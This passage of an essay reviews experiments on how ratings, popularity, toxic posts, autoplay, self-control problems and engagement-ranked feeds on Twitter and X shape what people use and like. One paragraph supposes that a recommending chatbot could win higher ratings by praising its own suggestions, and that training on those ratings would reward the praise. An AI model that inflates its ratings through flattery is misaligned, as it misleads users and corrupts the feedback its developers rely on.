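The counts made very little difference to the overall rate in either experiment. That doesn't settle the matter, because a higher rate for popular songs could have cancelled out a lower rate for unpopular ones. (The two experiments recruited rather different visitors, so it is safer to compare rates within each experiment than between them.)

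Krumme and colleagues tested the same idea with a two-step model. A simulated visitor first picks a song to play, based on how appealing its title is, where it sits on the screen and how many downloads it already has. The visitor then downloads the song with a fixed probability, which they took from the group that saw no counts. In this model, download counts can therefore change which songs people try but not what they think of them.

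The model has one adjustable number, for the strength of social influence. When tuned to fit the data, it produced a Gini coefficient of 0.40 for the first experiment, where the real value was 0.35, and 0.52 for the second, where the real value was 0.51. So the Music Lab charts could have arisen without anyone enjoying a song more because it was popular. But a model in which popularity had a small effect on enjoyment might fit just as well, so the result doesn't rule out such an effect.

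### Turning the charts upside down

If popularity made people enjoy a song more, a bad song falsely shown as popular should keep its lead. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested this with 48 songs and 12,207 participants, some of whom saw charts that inverted the songs' true popularity, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered. Participants who saw the inverted charts also downloaded fewer songs overall than those who saw the true charts.

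The fall in downloads suggests that the false chart did more to make people play bad songs than to make them download those songs. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover. Many people may follow the crowd, but if enough others choose the option they think is best, its count rises, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too. Krumme and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. When they extended the second experiment from 2,500 listens to 100,000, downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens because a larger share of listens went to better songs.

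This is mildly reassuring about recommenders of items that people can quickly judge for themselves, but less so about a feed that shows a post for one day, because a good post may disappear before it can recover.

### A false first vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a similar test on a live news site that works much like Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, which users could then vote on as usual.

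A fake positive vote made positive votes by later users 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Fake negative votes had no matching effect because users tended to correct them. This herding varied with the topic and with whether users were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies.

Muchnik and colleagues concluded that the increase came partly from people changing their opinions, partly from higher turnout, and partly from a general tendency on the site to vote comments up. Suppose 300 readers like a comment. If 10% of them vote, it gets 30 positive votes. If seeing an earlier positive vote raises their turnout to 13%, it gets 39, an increase of 30%, although nobody likes the comment any more than before. A company that saw only the vote totals could not tell how much each cause contributed to a comment's success.

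### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the shifts in ratings is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. This can happen even when the number is obviously irrelevant. In an experiment that Adomavicius and colleagues describe, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The result of the spin affected the estimates.

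People may also treat a recommendation as evidence. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where a queue suggests that the food is good. On this explanation, someone unsure whether a sitcom deserved three stars or four lets the system's recommendation decide. This fits the finding that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which anchoring alone would not predict.

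Conformity, or going along with other people to fit in, probably played some part in the voting experiment, since the effect depended on friends and enemies. It is a weak explanation for the other experiments. The Music Lab counts were anonymous. The sitcom viewers gave their ratings in private and the prediction came from a machine, though a few viewers may have wanted to please the researchers.

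Finally, the recommendation may change the experience itself. Someone who expects a funny programme might laugh more. This explanation matters most for the argument about malleable preferences, but the results of all these experiments can be explained without it. The film experiment can't have changed how people enjoyed the first viewing, and the Music Lab totals give little sign that popularity changed how people responded to what they heard.

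A better experiment could separate the four explanations. Researchers would show everyone the same sitcom and randomly assign each viewer a high predicted rating, a low one or none. They would tell some viewers that the number came from spinning a wheel, so any shift in those viewers' ratings toward the number would have to be anchoring. They would tell others that it came from a reliable system or was an average of other people's ratings, and have them rate the show either publicly or privately. A larger shift among those who rated publicly would suggest conformity.

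Varying when people see the prediction would help to detect a change in enjoyment. A prediction shown after an episode can't have made it funnier. If it shifted ratings as much as one shown beforehand, there would be little reason to think that the earlier prediction had changed how people experienced the episode. A larger shift from the earlier prediction would be harder to interpret, since that prediction might have changed what people noticed as well as how much they enjoyed the episode. Measures that don't rely on ratings, such as how often people laughed, would then be useful.

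The researchers would also need to bring everyone back, perhaps a month later, and let them choose programmes from a neutral menu with no predictions. If people who had seen the high prediction chose more episodes of the same sitcom, the false prediction would have had a lasting effect on what they wanted. If they also chose more of other sitcoms, that would suggest a change in taste rather than a lasting fondness for one programme.

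The existing experiments did not test whether people's tastes changed over the long term. Adomavicius and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of their predictions. Music Lab allowed each person to take part once and did not test their tastes afterwards. The voting experiment lasted five months, but it tracked the ratings of comments rather than the tastes of the people who read them. The results would therefore be the same whether a false rating changed someone's answer for ten minutes or their taste for years.

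Experiments on chatbot recommendations would need a slightly different design, because a language model can give reasons as well as a number. It might tell a viewer to watch for the way two characters avoid each other's eyes, and the viewer might enjoy the episode more because of it. That resembles Daniel learning to hear what his friend heard in jazz, and it would be odd to call it a bias. An experiment would have to compare true reasons, false reasons and praise without reasons, and then measure people's enjoyment without the chatbot present. Otherwise a chatbot could get better ratings by praising its suggestions, and a company that trained it on those ratings would be rewarding the praise as well as the choice of programme.

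## Experiments on features that hold attention

A false rating or a chatbot's praise may make people like something more, but a feed can also hold people's attention with things they don't like. The argument that recommenders exploit their users depends on cases of this second kind, and heavy use alone doesn't identify them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suggest a way to identify them in *Digital addiction*. They define a feature as addictive, rather than simply engaging, if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment.

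For a full test, researchers therefore have to vary the feature to see whether use changes and also find out whether people would have chosen it beforehand, but few experiments do both.

### Negative headlines

Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012, became famous for headlines that people found hard to resist. Its editors often had to propose 25 for a single story. The site then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, which produced about 2.8 million clicks. They used a dictionary to count positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "awful" in each headline, and compared headlines for the same story.

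In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by a relative 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, adding 32 clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared.

Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so an editor who added "awful" may have changed other things too. For one story about a child and some cartoons, the site tested four headlines with one negative word each, and their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%. Differences between headlines can be much larger than the average effect of a negative word.

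Words linked to sadness raised the click rate, words linked to joy or fear lowered it, and anger had no clear effect. Moral words also lowered the click rate and weakened the effect of negative words. Earlier research had found that moralised and angry posts spread further. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people share in public, where they care about their reputation and their group, but click in private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negativity also helps with sharing. Moral language may matter mainly for sharing, though an exploratory analysis of the Upworthy data linked outrage to more clicks.

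Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, so some readers may have come for good news and clicked on bad news anyway. But nobody asked readers whether they were glad they had clicked, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how they felt. A person may think it right to read about something sad. The researchers also found that click rates fell over the site's life, perhaps because its style was no longer new.

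### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether hostile posts keep people on a site. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. In its description, they wrote that it might change pages to improve them, but did not mention toxicity. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people did. Then, for six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them.

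A classifier gave each post and comment a score from 0 to 1, which roughly represented the proportion of human raters who would call it toxic. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, typically in about 0.4 seconds. This removed 6.6% of the content and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The researchers then compared how much each group's behaviour had changed since the first two weeks.

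When the extension hid toxic posts, active time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube fell by 0.6 minutes, or 7%. Time on Twitter did not change significantly. An increase in use might have been expected, because the raters' definition of toxic included being likely to make people leave a discussion. Participants also scrolled past 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and about 6% fewer on Twitter, although the Twitter figure is less certain. These counts include the few advertisements the extension hid, so the fall isn't simply a result of hiding them.

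People also opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter. The evidence of a change in likes, posts and reposts was much weaker. People seem more willing to look at toxic content than to endorse it in public, so a ranking formula that gives weight to clicks and viewing time will probably favour toxic content more than one that counts only likes.

Participants in the hiding group shifted some of the lost time to 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit, and spent 1.8 more minutes a day there. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose users' time and advertising to one that doesn't.

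The average toxicity of what participants posted also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. They may have become more polite, or they may have had fewer insults to answer. A survey at the end found no difference between the groups in how toxic they judged seven example posts, so there is no sign that their standards had shifted. But only about half of the participants answered the survey, and it could have missed a modest change.

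The findings on engagement are strongest for Facebook. Under a more cautious method that allows for similarity between each person's days, the effect on the overall engagement index was significant only at the 10% level. The effects on Facebook engagement and on the toxicity of people's own posts were more robust.

These results don't show whether people wanted to see the toxic posts, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 4,120 Americans copied out two posts as practice for a paid job. Some people got a toxic second post, and others got a milder version of it. In one pair, the writer of the toxic version declared hatred of Black people, and the milder version changed one word so that the writer hated Mondays. In the other pair, the toxic version contained an obscene insult, which the milder version replaced with a polite remark that the reader was misguided.

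Participants could click to see three comments under the post, but they earned nothing for clicking. They then named the lowest payment they would accept to copy out 100 more posts. The lowest bidder would get the job and be paid the second-lowest bid, so people had a reason to answer honestly. If clicking on comments meant that people liked a post, those who saw a toxic post should have asked for less.

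Toxic posts raised the proportion of people who clicked by 6.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 34%. The hateful post had the larger effect, 9.4 points, yet people who saw it asked for $0.62 more to do the job and rated the posts less entertaining. The obscene post didn't change how much people asked for, and they found it more entertaining than the polite one. The hateful post therefore comes close to being the kind of content on which the argument against recommenders depends, content that gets more engagement from people who would rather not see it.

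The evidence on price is weak, though, because the difference is no longer significant without the pilot study, or without the participants who failed a comprehension question. The May 2026 version of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' abstract still includes the claim that toxic posts arouse curiosity, but omits an earlier statement about welfare.

In a much larger trial, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts for some of the 8 million users in an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, and use of the platform fell by 35%. A random feed is worse in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the drop in use was due to the reduced toxicity. Users with the random feed also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that some of the demand for these posts doesn't depend on the ranking. Both trials suggest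 that platforms have a commercial reason to show hostile posts, but only audits of live feeds can establish whether platforms amplify them.

### Autoplay, endless feeds and notifications

Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, is a clear example of choice architecture because it changes only a default. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) tested it with 76 Netflix users in the United States in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*. Switching autoplay off reduced both average daily viewing time and average session length.

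Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, so autoplay meets the first part of the test for an addictive feature but only partly meets the second. Some of the extra viewing may have come from people who were happy not to have to use the remote control. The trial was also small, and a Netflix episode is much longer than a TikTok clip, so we can't use the results to estimate how much autoplay adds to the use of short-video feeds.

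Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page. Like autoplay, it could hold attention by removing a pause in which people might decide to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves, that pause would give the reflective self a chance to leave. The analogy is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Allcott and colleagues mention infinite scroll and autoplay among the features that companies often design to maximise engagement, but their experiment varied neither. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving some users a feed that stops every 20 posts and asks whether they want more. They would also have to ask users on a later day which version they would like to keep, since people might use the endless feed more because it is more convenient.

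Notifications bring people back to an app. *Media mastery and digital devices* describes habits as automatic, repeated behaviour that external cues set off, and a buzzing phone is an obvious cue. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, over 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. They might have been responding to overnight notifications, following a habit that persists without them, or turning off an alarm. Switching notifications off for a random half of users would help separate these explanations. Researchers would need to treat messages from friends differently from alerts about strangers' posts, because people are much more likely to want the messages.

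### Slot machines and dopamine

Critics often compare pulling down to refresh a feed with pulling the lever of a slot machine. The comparison draws on classic experiments in which animals got food after an unpredictable number of lever presses and pressed quickly and persistently. Slot machines pay out in a similar way, and feeds supposedly reward users similarly, because users never know whether the next post will be dull or wonderful.

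Some parts of the comparison are sound. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, so a person can be addicted without taking a drug. Allcott and colleagues point out that social media, like gambling apps, is always available and that companies continually refine it through A/B tests. But these similarities don't involve unpredictable rewards, and neither their experiment nor the one on toxic posts varied how predictable the rewards were.

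A feed also differs from a slot machine in ways that might matter. A slot machine's next spin is as likely to win as its last, while the posts in an engagement-based feed should become less rewarding, on average, as the user scrolls. People also lose money on slot machines, and trying to win it back is part of what ruins gamblers.

An experiment could isolate the effect of unpredictability by showing two groups equally appealing posts, with the best ones at regular intervals for one group and irregular intervals for the other. If the second group scrolled for longer, that would support the idea, borrowed from research on animals and gambling, that feeds hold attention through "variable reward". Until someone shows this, the idea is a reasonable hypothesis.

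Claims about dopamine are less informative than they seem. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that has an important role in learning about rewards, and many ordinary pleasures involve it, including food and music. A rise in dopamine while someone scrolls could therefore accompany a harmful compulsion or simple enjoyment of a friend's holiday photographs. The experiments on headlines, toxic posts and time limits measured clicks, minutes and prices, not brain activity, so their results do not depend on any theory about dopamine.

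### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott and colleagues estimated how much of their total use people would rather avoid, instead of testing one feature. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. The participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which the researchers count as social media.

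Economists use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something more today increases use later. Self-control problems lead people to use something more than they intended. The experiment had a separate treatment for each.

To measure habit formation, the researchers spent three weeks paying some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their daily social media use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using social media for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of 8%.

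To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% used it. App use among everyone given the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, although someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay to be locked out of their own apps.

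The best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from a model that combines these measurements. The payments indicate how strongly people respond to incentives and how long a change in use lasts. The limits indicate how much less use people choose when they decide in advance. Allcott and colleagues estimated the model's main parameters from the experimental results, then calculated that people would use the apps 48 minutes less per day if they had no self-control problems.

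That is more than twice the effect of the limits, partly because habits make the effect of temptation accumulate. A simplified example shows how. Suppose temptation adds 36 minutes a day directly, and a quarter of any extra use carries over from one period to the next. The 36 minutes then lead to 9 more in the next period, 2.25 in the one after that, and so on:

36 + 9 + 2.25 + … = 36 / (1 − 0.25) = 48 minutes

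Removing temptation for good would therefore reduce daily use by 48 minutes in the end, although its direct effect is only 36. (The 36 minutes and the quarter are invented for the example.)

In the original paper, Allcott and colleagues also report that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. The design helped to reveal the inattention to habit formation because participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who understood their own habits would have started cutting down immediately to make the paid weeks easier.

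Participants differed widely from the average. For 22% of them, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day, while for 13% they account for more than 100 minutes. The sample wasn't representative, and reweighting it to match the American population raises the estimate. But the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues think that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. The experiment also took place before short videos had spread to most platforms, and it included nobody under 18.

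The 31% includes time spent on web browsers and messages from friends, and the experiment did not vary the ranking or interface, so the figure does not isolate the effect of recommenders. Even a dull chronological feed might tempt people to stay longer than they had planned. To find the recommender's share, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different feeds and see whether people set stricter limits on some of them.

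### Habit or addiction?

In January 2026, as families' claims that social media companies had deliberately made addictive products came to trial in Los Angeles, Techdirt published Mike Masnick's opinion piece *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*. It argues that most heavy use is habit and that calling it addiction hurts people. Masnick relies on a study in *Scientific Reports* that surveyed a nationally representative sample of adult Instagram users. About 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction on a standard questionnaire, but 18% agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted.

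The same researchers then ran an experiment. Before answering questions, some participants read a warning from the US Surgeon General that frequent, excessive social media use is addictive, and thought about their own "addictive" use of Instagram. The others only answered the questions. Those who had read the warning felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut down.

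According to Techdirt, people with a phone habit reach for their phones because they have done so many times in the same situation, not because of cravings or withdrawal, as in addiction. Willpower works poorly against a habit. Removing the cue, for example by leaving the phone in another room, works better, but people who believe they are helpless addicts may never try it.

The point about labels is a good one, but the experiment is limited. The introduction took about two minutes, and the reported results cover how people felt and what they remembered just afterwards, not how much they used Instagram later. The failed attempts to cut down happened before people read the warning, so the warning must have changed which attempts they recalled or what they counted as an attempt.

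The 2% figure also depends on where one sets the threshold for addiction. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, 41% of people said they often or always experienced at least one sign from a list associated with more severe addiction. One sign is far from a diagnosis, and one survey asked about Instagram while the other asked about smartphones. As *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes, neither the DSM nor the World Health Organization's list of diseases defines social media addiction as a disorder, so there is no official threshold. Habit and addiction may also overlap. *Predictors of social networking service addiction* cites earlier research in which stronger habits went with more symptoms of addiction.

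Much of the disagreement is about the word "addiction". Allcott and colleagues say that many people are addicted to social media, but they mean habit combined with poor self-control, and they don't claim to have diagnosed anyone. Their figure of 48 minutes a day doesn't depend on the term. Time limits also fit Techdirt's advice quite well, since they change the situation instead of relying on willpower.

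Heavy use can be harmful even when it is a habit rather than an addiction. According to the *Scientific Reports* study, habits can lose their connection to the reasons that started them. If so, a company is wrong to treat every visit as a revealed preference, whether the visitor is addicted or just used to opening the app on the bus.

### Staying because everyone else does

Even people with perfect self-control can use something they wish didn't exist. Someone may find Instagram tedious but stay because all her classmates arrange their parties there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with more than 1,000 American college students.

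The researchers first asked how much money students would need to give up their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They would later make a randomly chosen offer, which students would receive only if it was at least as much as they had asked for, so a student who asked for too much could miss a deal they would have liked. Next, students answered the same question assuming that the other participants at their university had been asked to give up their accounts in return for payment. Finally, students said how much they would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own.

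| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user, after others have been asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row shows the usual economic measure of a product's value to its users, and by that measure both platforms look valuable. The last row shows the platform's value compared with it not existing, and this value is negative for both. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave.

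The two rows can be combined to estimate how bad it is to be the only one left out. If a student's well-being in a world without TikTok is set at zero, using it alongside everyone else is worth −$24. Being the only one to leave would make the student another $55 worse off, for a total of −$79. The student stays because losing $24 is better than losing $79. For Instagram, using it alongside everyone else is worth −$6 and being the only non-user is worth −$53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and note that it can catch even fully rational people.

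The same method gave a clearly positive value for map apps, so students weren't simply expressing dislike of phones or technology companies. In a later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues report why people kept using a platform they wished everyone would leave. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users.

There are reasons to doubt the dollar figures. The collective deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that people who thought it more likely gave even more negative values. About half of those who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been keener to quit. The ranking of the platforms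 also reversed when users were simply asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, with 33% of TikTok users saying yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. It seems safe to conclude that many students feel trapped, but not that TikTok traps them more than Instagram does.

The trap gives companies a reason to make it unpleasant not to use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone, which may increase iPhone sales by attaching a stigma to not having one. A feature like this can increase use without making the product better for anyone.

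### Losses without a change in values

Allcott and colleagues also estimate that poor self-control costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to the same users. By these figures, people gain much more from having social media than they lose by overusing it. However, the larger figures rely on the ordinary measure of value, which the trap experiment suggests can overstate what people gain from a platform's existence. The losses from poor self-control and from the trap may also reinforce each other, because one person's excessive use makes it harder for friends to stay away.

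Paying people to cut down improved their well-being slightly, raising an overall measure by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The time limits had a smaller effect on the overall measure, and that effect could have been due to chance.

All of these losses can occur while people's values stay the same, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Researchers usually calculate the losses by comparing a person's use with what that person would have chosen in advance and treating the excess as a loss, which requires a fairly stable standard.

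Of the results in these experiments, the reduction in app use that lasted six weeks after the payments comes closest to showing a change in what people want. But people may have lost some of their taste for the apps, broken an automatic routine or found something better to do in the evenings. Phone Dashboard recorded only minutes of use, so distinguishing between these explanations would also require testing people's tastes on a neutral menu.

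## Audits comparing feeds with users' stated values

Researchers can audit a platform's live feed to find out whether it promotes hostile posts. They record what the algorithm shows a person, compare it with what that person would have seen without the algorithm, and ask the person what they think of the posts.

If a woman's feed is full of angry political posts, she may simply follow angry people. A chronological feed is a good baseline because it reflects her choice of accounts but not the algorithm's ranking. If the ranked feed is angrier than the baseline, her choice of accounts can't be the whole explanation. But she might like the angriest posts best and have had no way to ask for more of them, in which case the ranking helps her, so a good audit also asks her about the posts.

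### Anger on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes one such audit, conducted on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 people. A Chrome extension collected the first ten posts from each participant's engagement-based feed, covering the page so that participants didn't see the posts early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed.

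Participants then answered questions about all the posts, shown in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about the left and the right.

An earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the averages for each feed. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 responses.

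| Measure | Chronological | Engagement-based | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| Posts attacking the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
| Reader wants such posts (−1 to 1), all posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts (−1 to 1), political posts | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

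For most rows, the standard deviation measures how much chronological feeds vary from person to person. The difference in authors' anger is therefore almost half that usual variation, although most posts in both the engagement-based and chronological feeds contained little anger. Among political posts alone, the difference was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations. Posts from the engagement-based feed also made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

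Milli and colleagues found that readers felt more of all four measured emotions, including happiness and anger, with the engagement-based feed. They had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring people back.

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether engaging content differs from what people value. Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall but liked its political choices somewhat less than the political posts in the chronological feed. This suggests that the algorithm did better with posts about other subjects. People still wanted to see most of the political posts it picked. Each "yes" counted as 1, each "indifferent" as 0 and each "no" as −1, so a score of 0.47 could mean 60% yes, 27% indifferent and 13% no.

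Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so usage figures alone would not have shown that users were less happy with the political tweets it selected.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a different feed. They took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, put those marked "yes" first and those marked "no" last, broke ties at random and kept the top ten.

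Compared with the engagement-based feed, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in the posts and in readers' reactions to them. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side, and less hostile, but because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both feeds. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

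Users might therefore get a calmer feed that is also more one-sided. In contrast, research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that engagement-based ranking favoured people's own racial or religious group and that ranking by stated preference reduced this tendency. A preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate, which would explain why asking people to reflect doesn't remove it.

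A small change to the rule avoided much of the problem. Suppose someone says yes to 12 posts, three of which attack the other side. The feed has room for only ten, so random tie-breaking keeps 2.5 of the attacks on average. If the system drops hostile posts first, it keeps only one, and the person still sees only posts they said yes to. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

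The simulation could choose from only about twenty posts, and engagement-based ranking had selected half of them. A real platform has far more posts, perhaps including civil ones by political opponents that users would be glad to see. But it would also have far fewer answers from which to predict what people want, since most users rarely fill in surveys or press "show less".

### The accounts that gained

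A feed can become angrier by picking the angriest posts from the usual accounts or by showing different accounts. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same Twitter data to see which accounts gained exposure. About 77% of the original participants leaned left, so the researchers matched all 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left. They then counted how many of these 376 had each account in their feeds.

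Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the engagement-based feeds of 179. The Associated Press appeared for 52 people in the chronological feeds but only 12 in the engagement-based ones. *The New York Times*, the BBC and *The Onion* also reached far fewer people in the engagement-based feeds, while several right-wing commentators reached more. Right-leaning accounts as a group gained more from engagement-based ranking than left-leaning ones, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

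Efstratiou and colleagues then examined 2,667 accounts for characteristics that might explain these changes. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted since buying Twitter reached about 1.5 more participants than otherwise similar accounts. Accounts that posted more "agitating" material, which stirs up controversy or conflict, also gained visibility. Accounts that posted more about politics lost visibility once the researchers controlled for how agitating their posts were. The algorithm therefore seems to have favoured agitating posts rather than political posts in general.

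Right-leaning accounts posted the most agitating material and had more contact with Musk. After adjusting for these and other differences, Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over politically neutral ones. They conclude that right-leaning accounts probably benefited from their behaviour and Musk's attention, not from their politics itself. But left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones, so the measured behaviour doesn't explain the whole political difference.

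These are correlations, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were already becoming popular. The study also relied on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label posts as agitating. In one researcher's blind check of 200 labels, the model scored 0.7 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, which is good enough to detect a broad pattern but not to judge a particular account.

### Comparing values on X

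People may have firm values without having an opinion on every post, so Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds with users' stated values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). (Ziv Epstein is not the Epstein who studied search rankings and voting.) In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values using Schwartz's list of 19, and a browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds.

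A language model then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers had trained it on labels from human raters and designed it to allow for disagreements among them. Using posts from the accounts each participant followed, they estimated whether expressing a particular value made a post more likely to be promoted in the For You feed. This gave each value an amplification score.

Finally, they compared the order of each person's values with the order of the amplification scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties,

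ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose someone ranks four values as caring, tradition, security and pleasure, while the algorithm amplifies tradition most, then security, pleasure and caring. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 12. The correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. In this example, the algorithm has moved the person's most important value to the bottom but left the other three in the same order.

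People's values had a correlation of 0.302 with the posts available from accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that suited them fairly well. The average correlation between their values and what X amplified was −0.150, which means the ranking mildly favored posts that suited them less.

X gave the largest boost to the group of values that Schwartz calls conservation, which covers tradition, security and following rules. It was less likely to promote posts expressing care for others, dependability or concern for the natural world.

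| People's values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What they thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The misalignment was much greater for Democrats than for Republicans. In a second study, planned in advance to check the first, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.037, for Republicans. There is therefore good evidence that X amplifies values at odds with its users' own among Democrats, but not among Republicans. Members of both parties also overestimated how well the algorithm suited their values.

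This difference could arise even if X treats Democrats and Republicans the same way. The amplification scores appear to describe the whole sample. If X promoted tradition and security equally for everyone, and Republicans ranked those values higher than Democrats did, the feed would match Republicans' values more closely. The calculation also leaves out posts from accounts people don't follow, which the For You feed includes.

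### Replies to disagreeable posts

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain why the algorithm departs from people's values. People mostly liked and reposted material that matched their values, but their replies were only weakly correlated with their values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Twitter's 2023 formula weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, the algorithm could learn to show them more such posts, which would draw more replies.

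This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. In the 24 hours after collecting the feeds, the researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies on posts with value labels, from only 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies, and the correlations for replies are close to zero. X might also have changed the 2023 weights before the audit.

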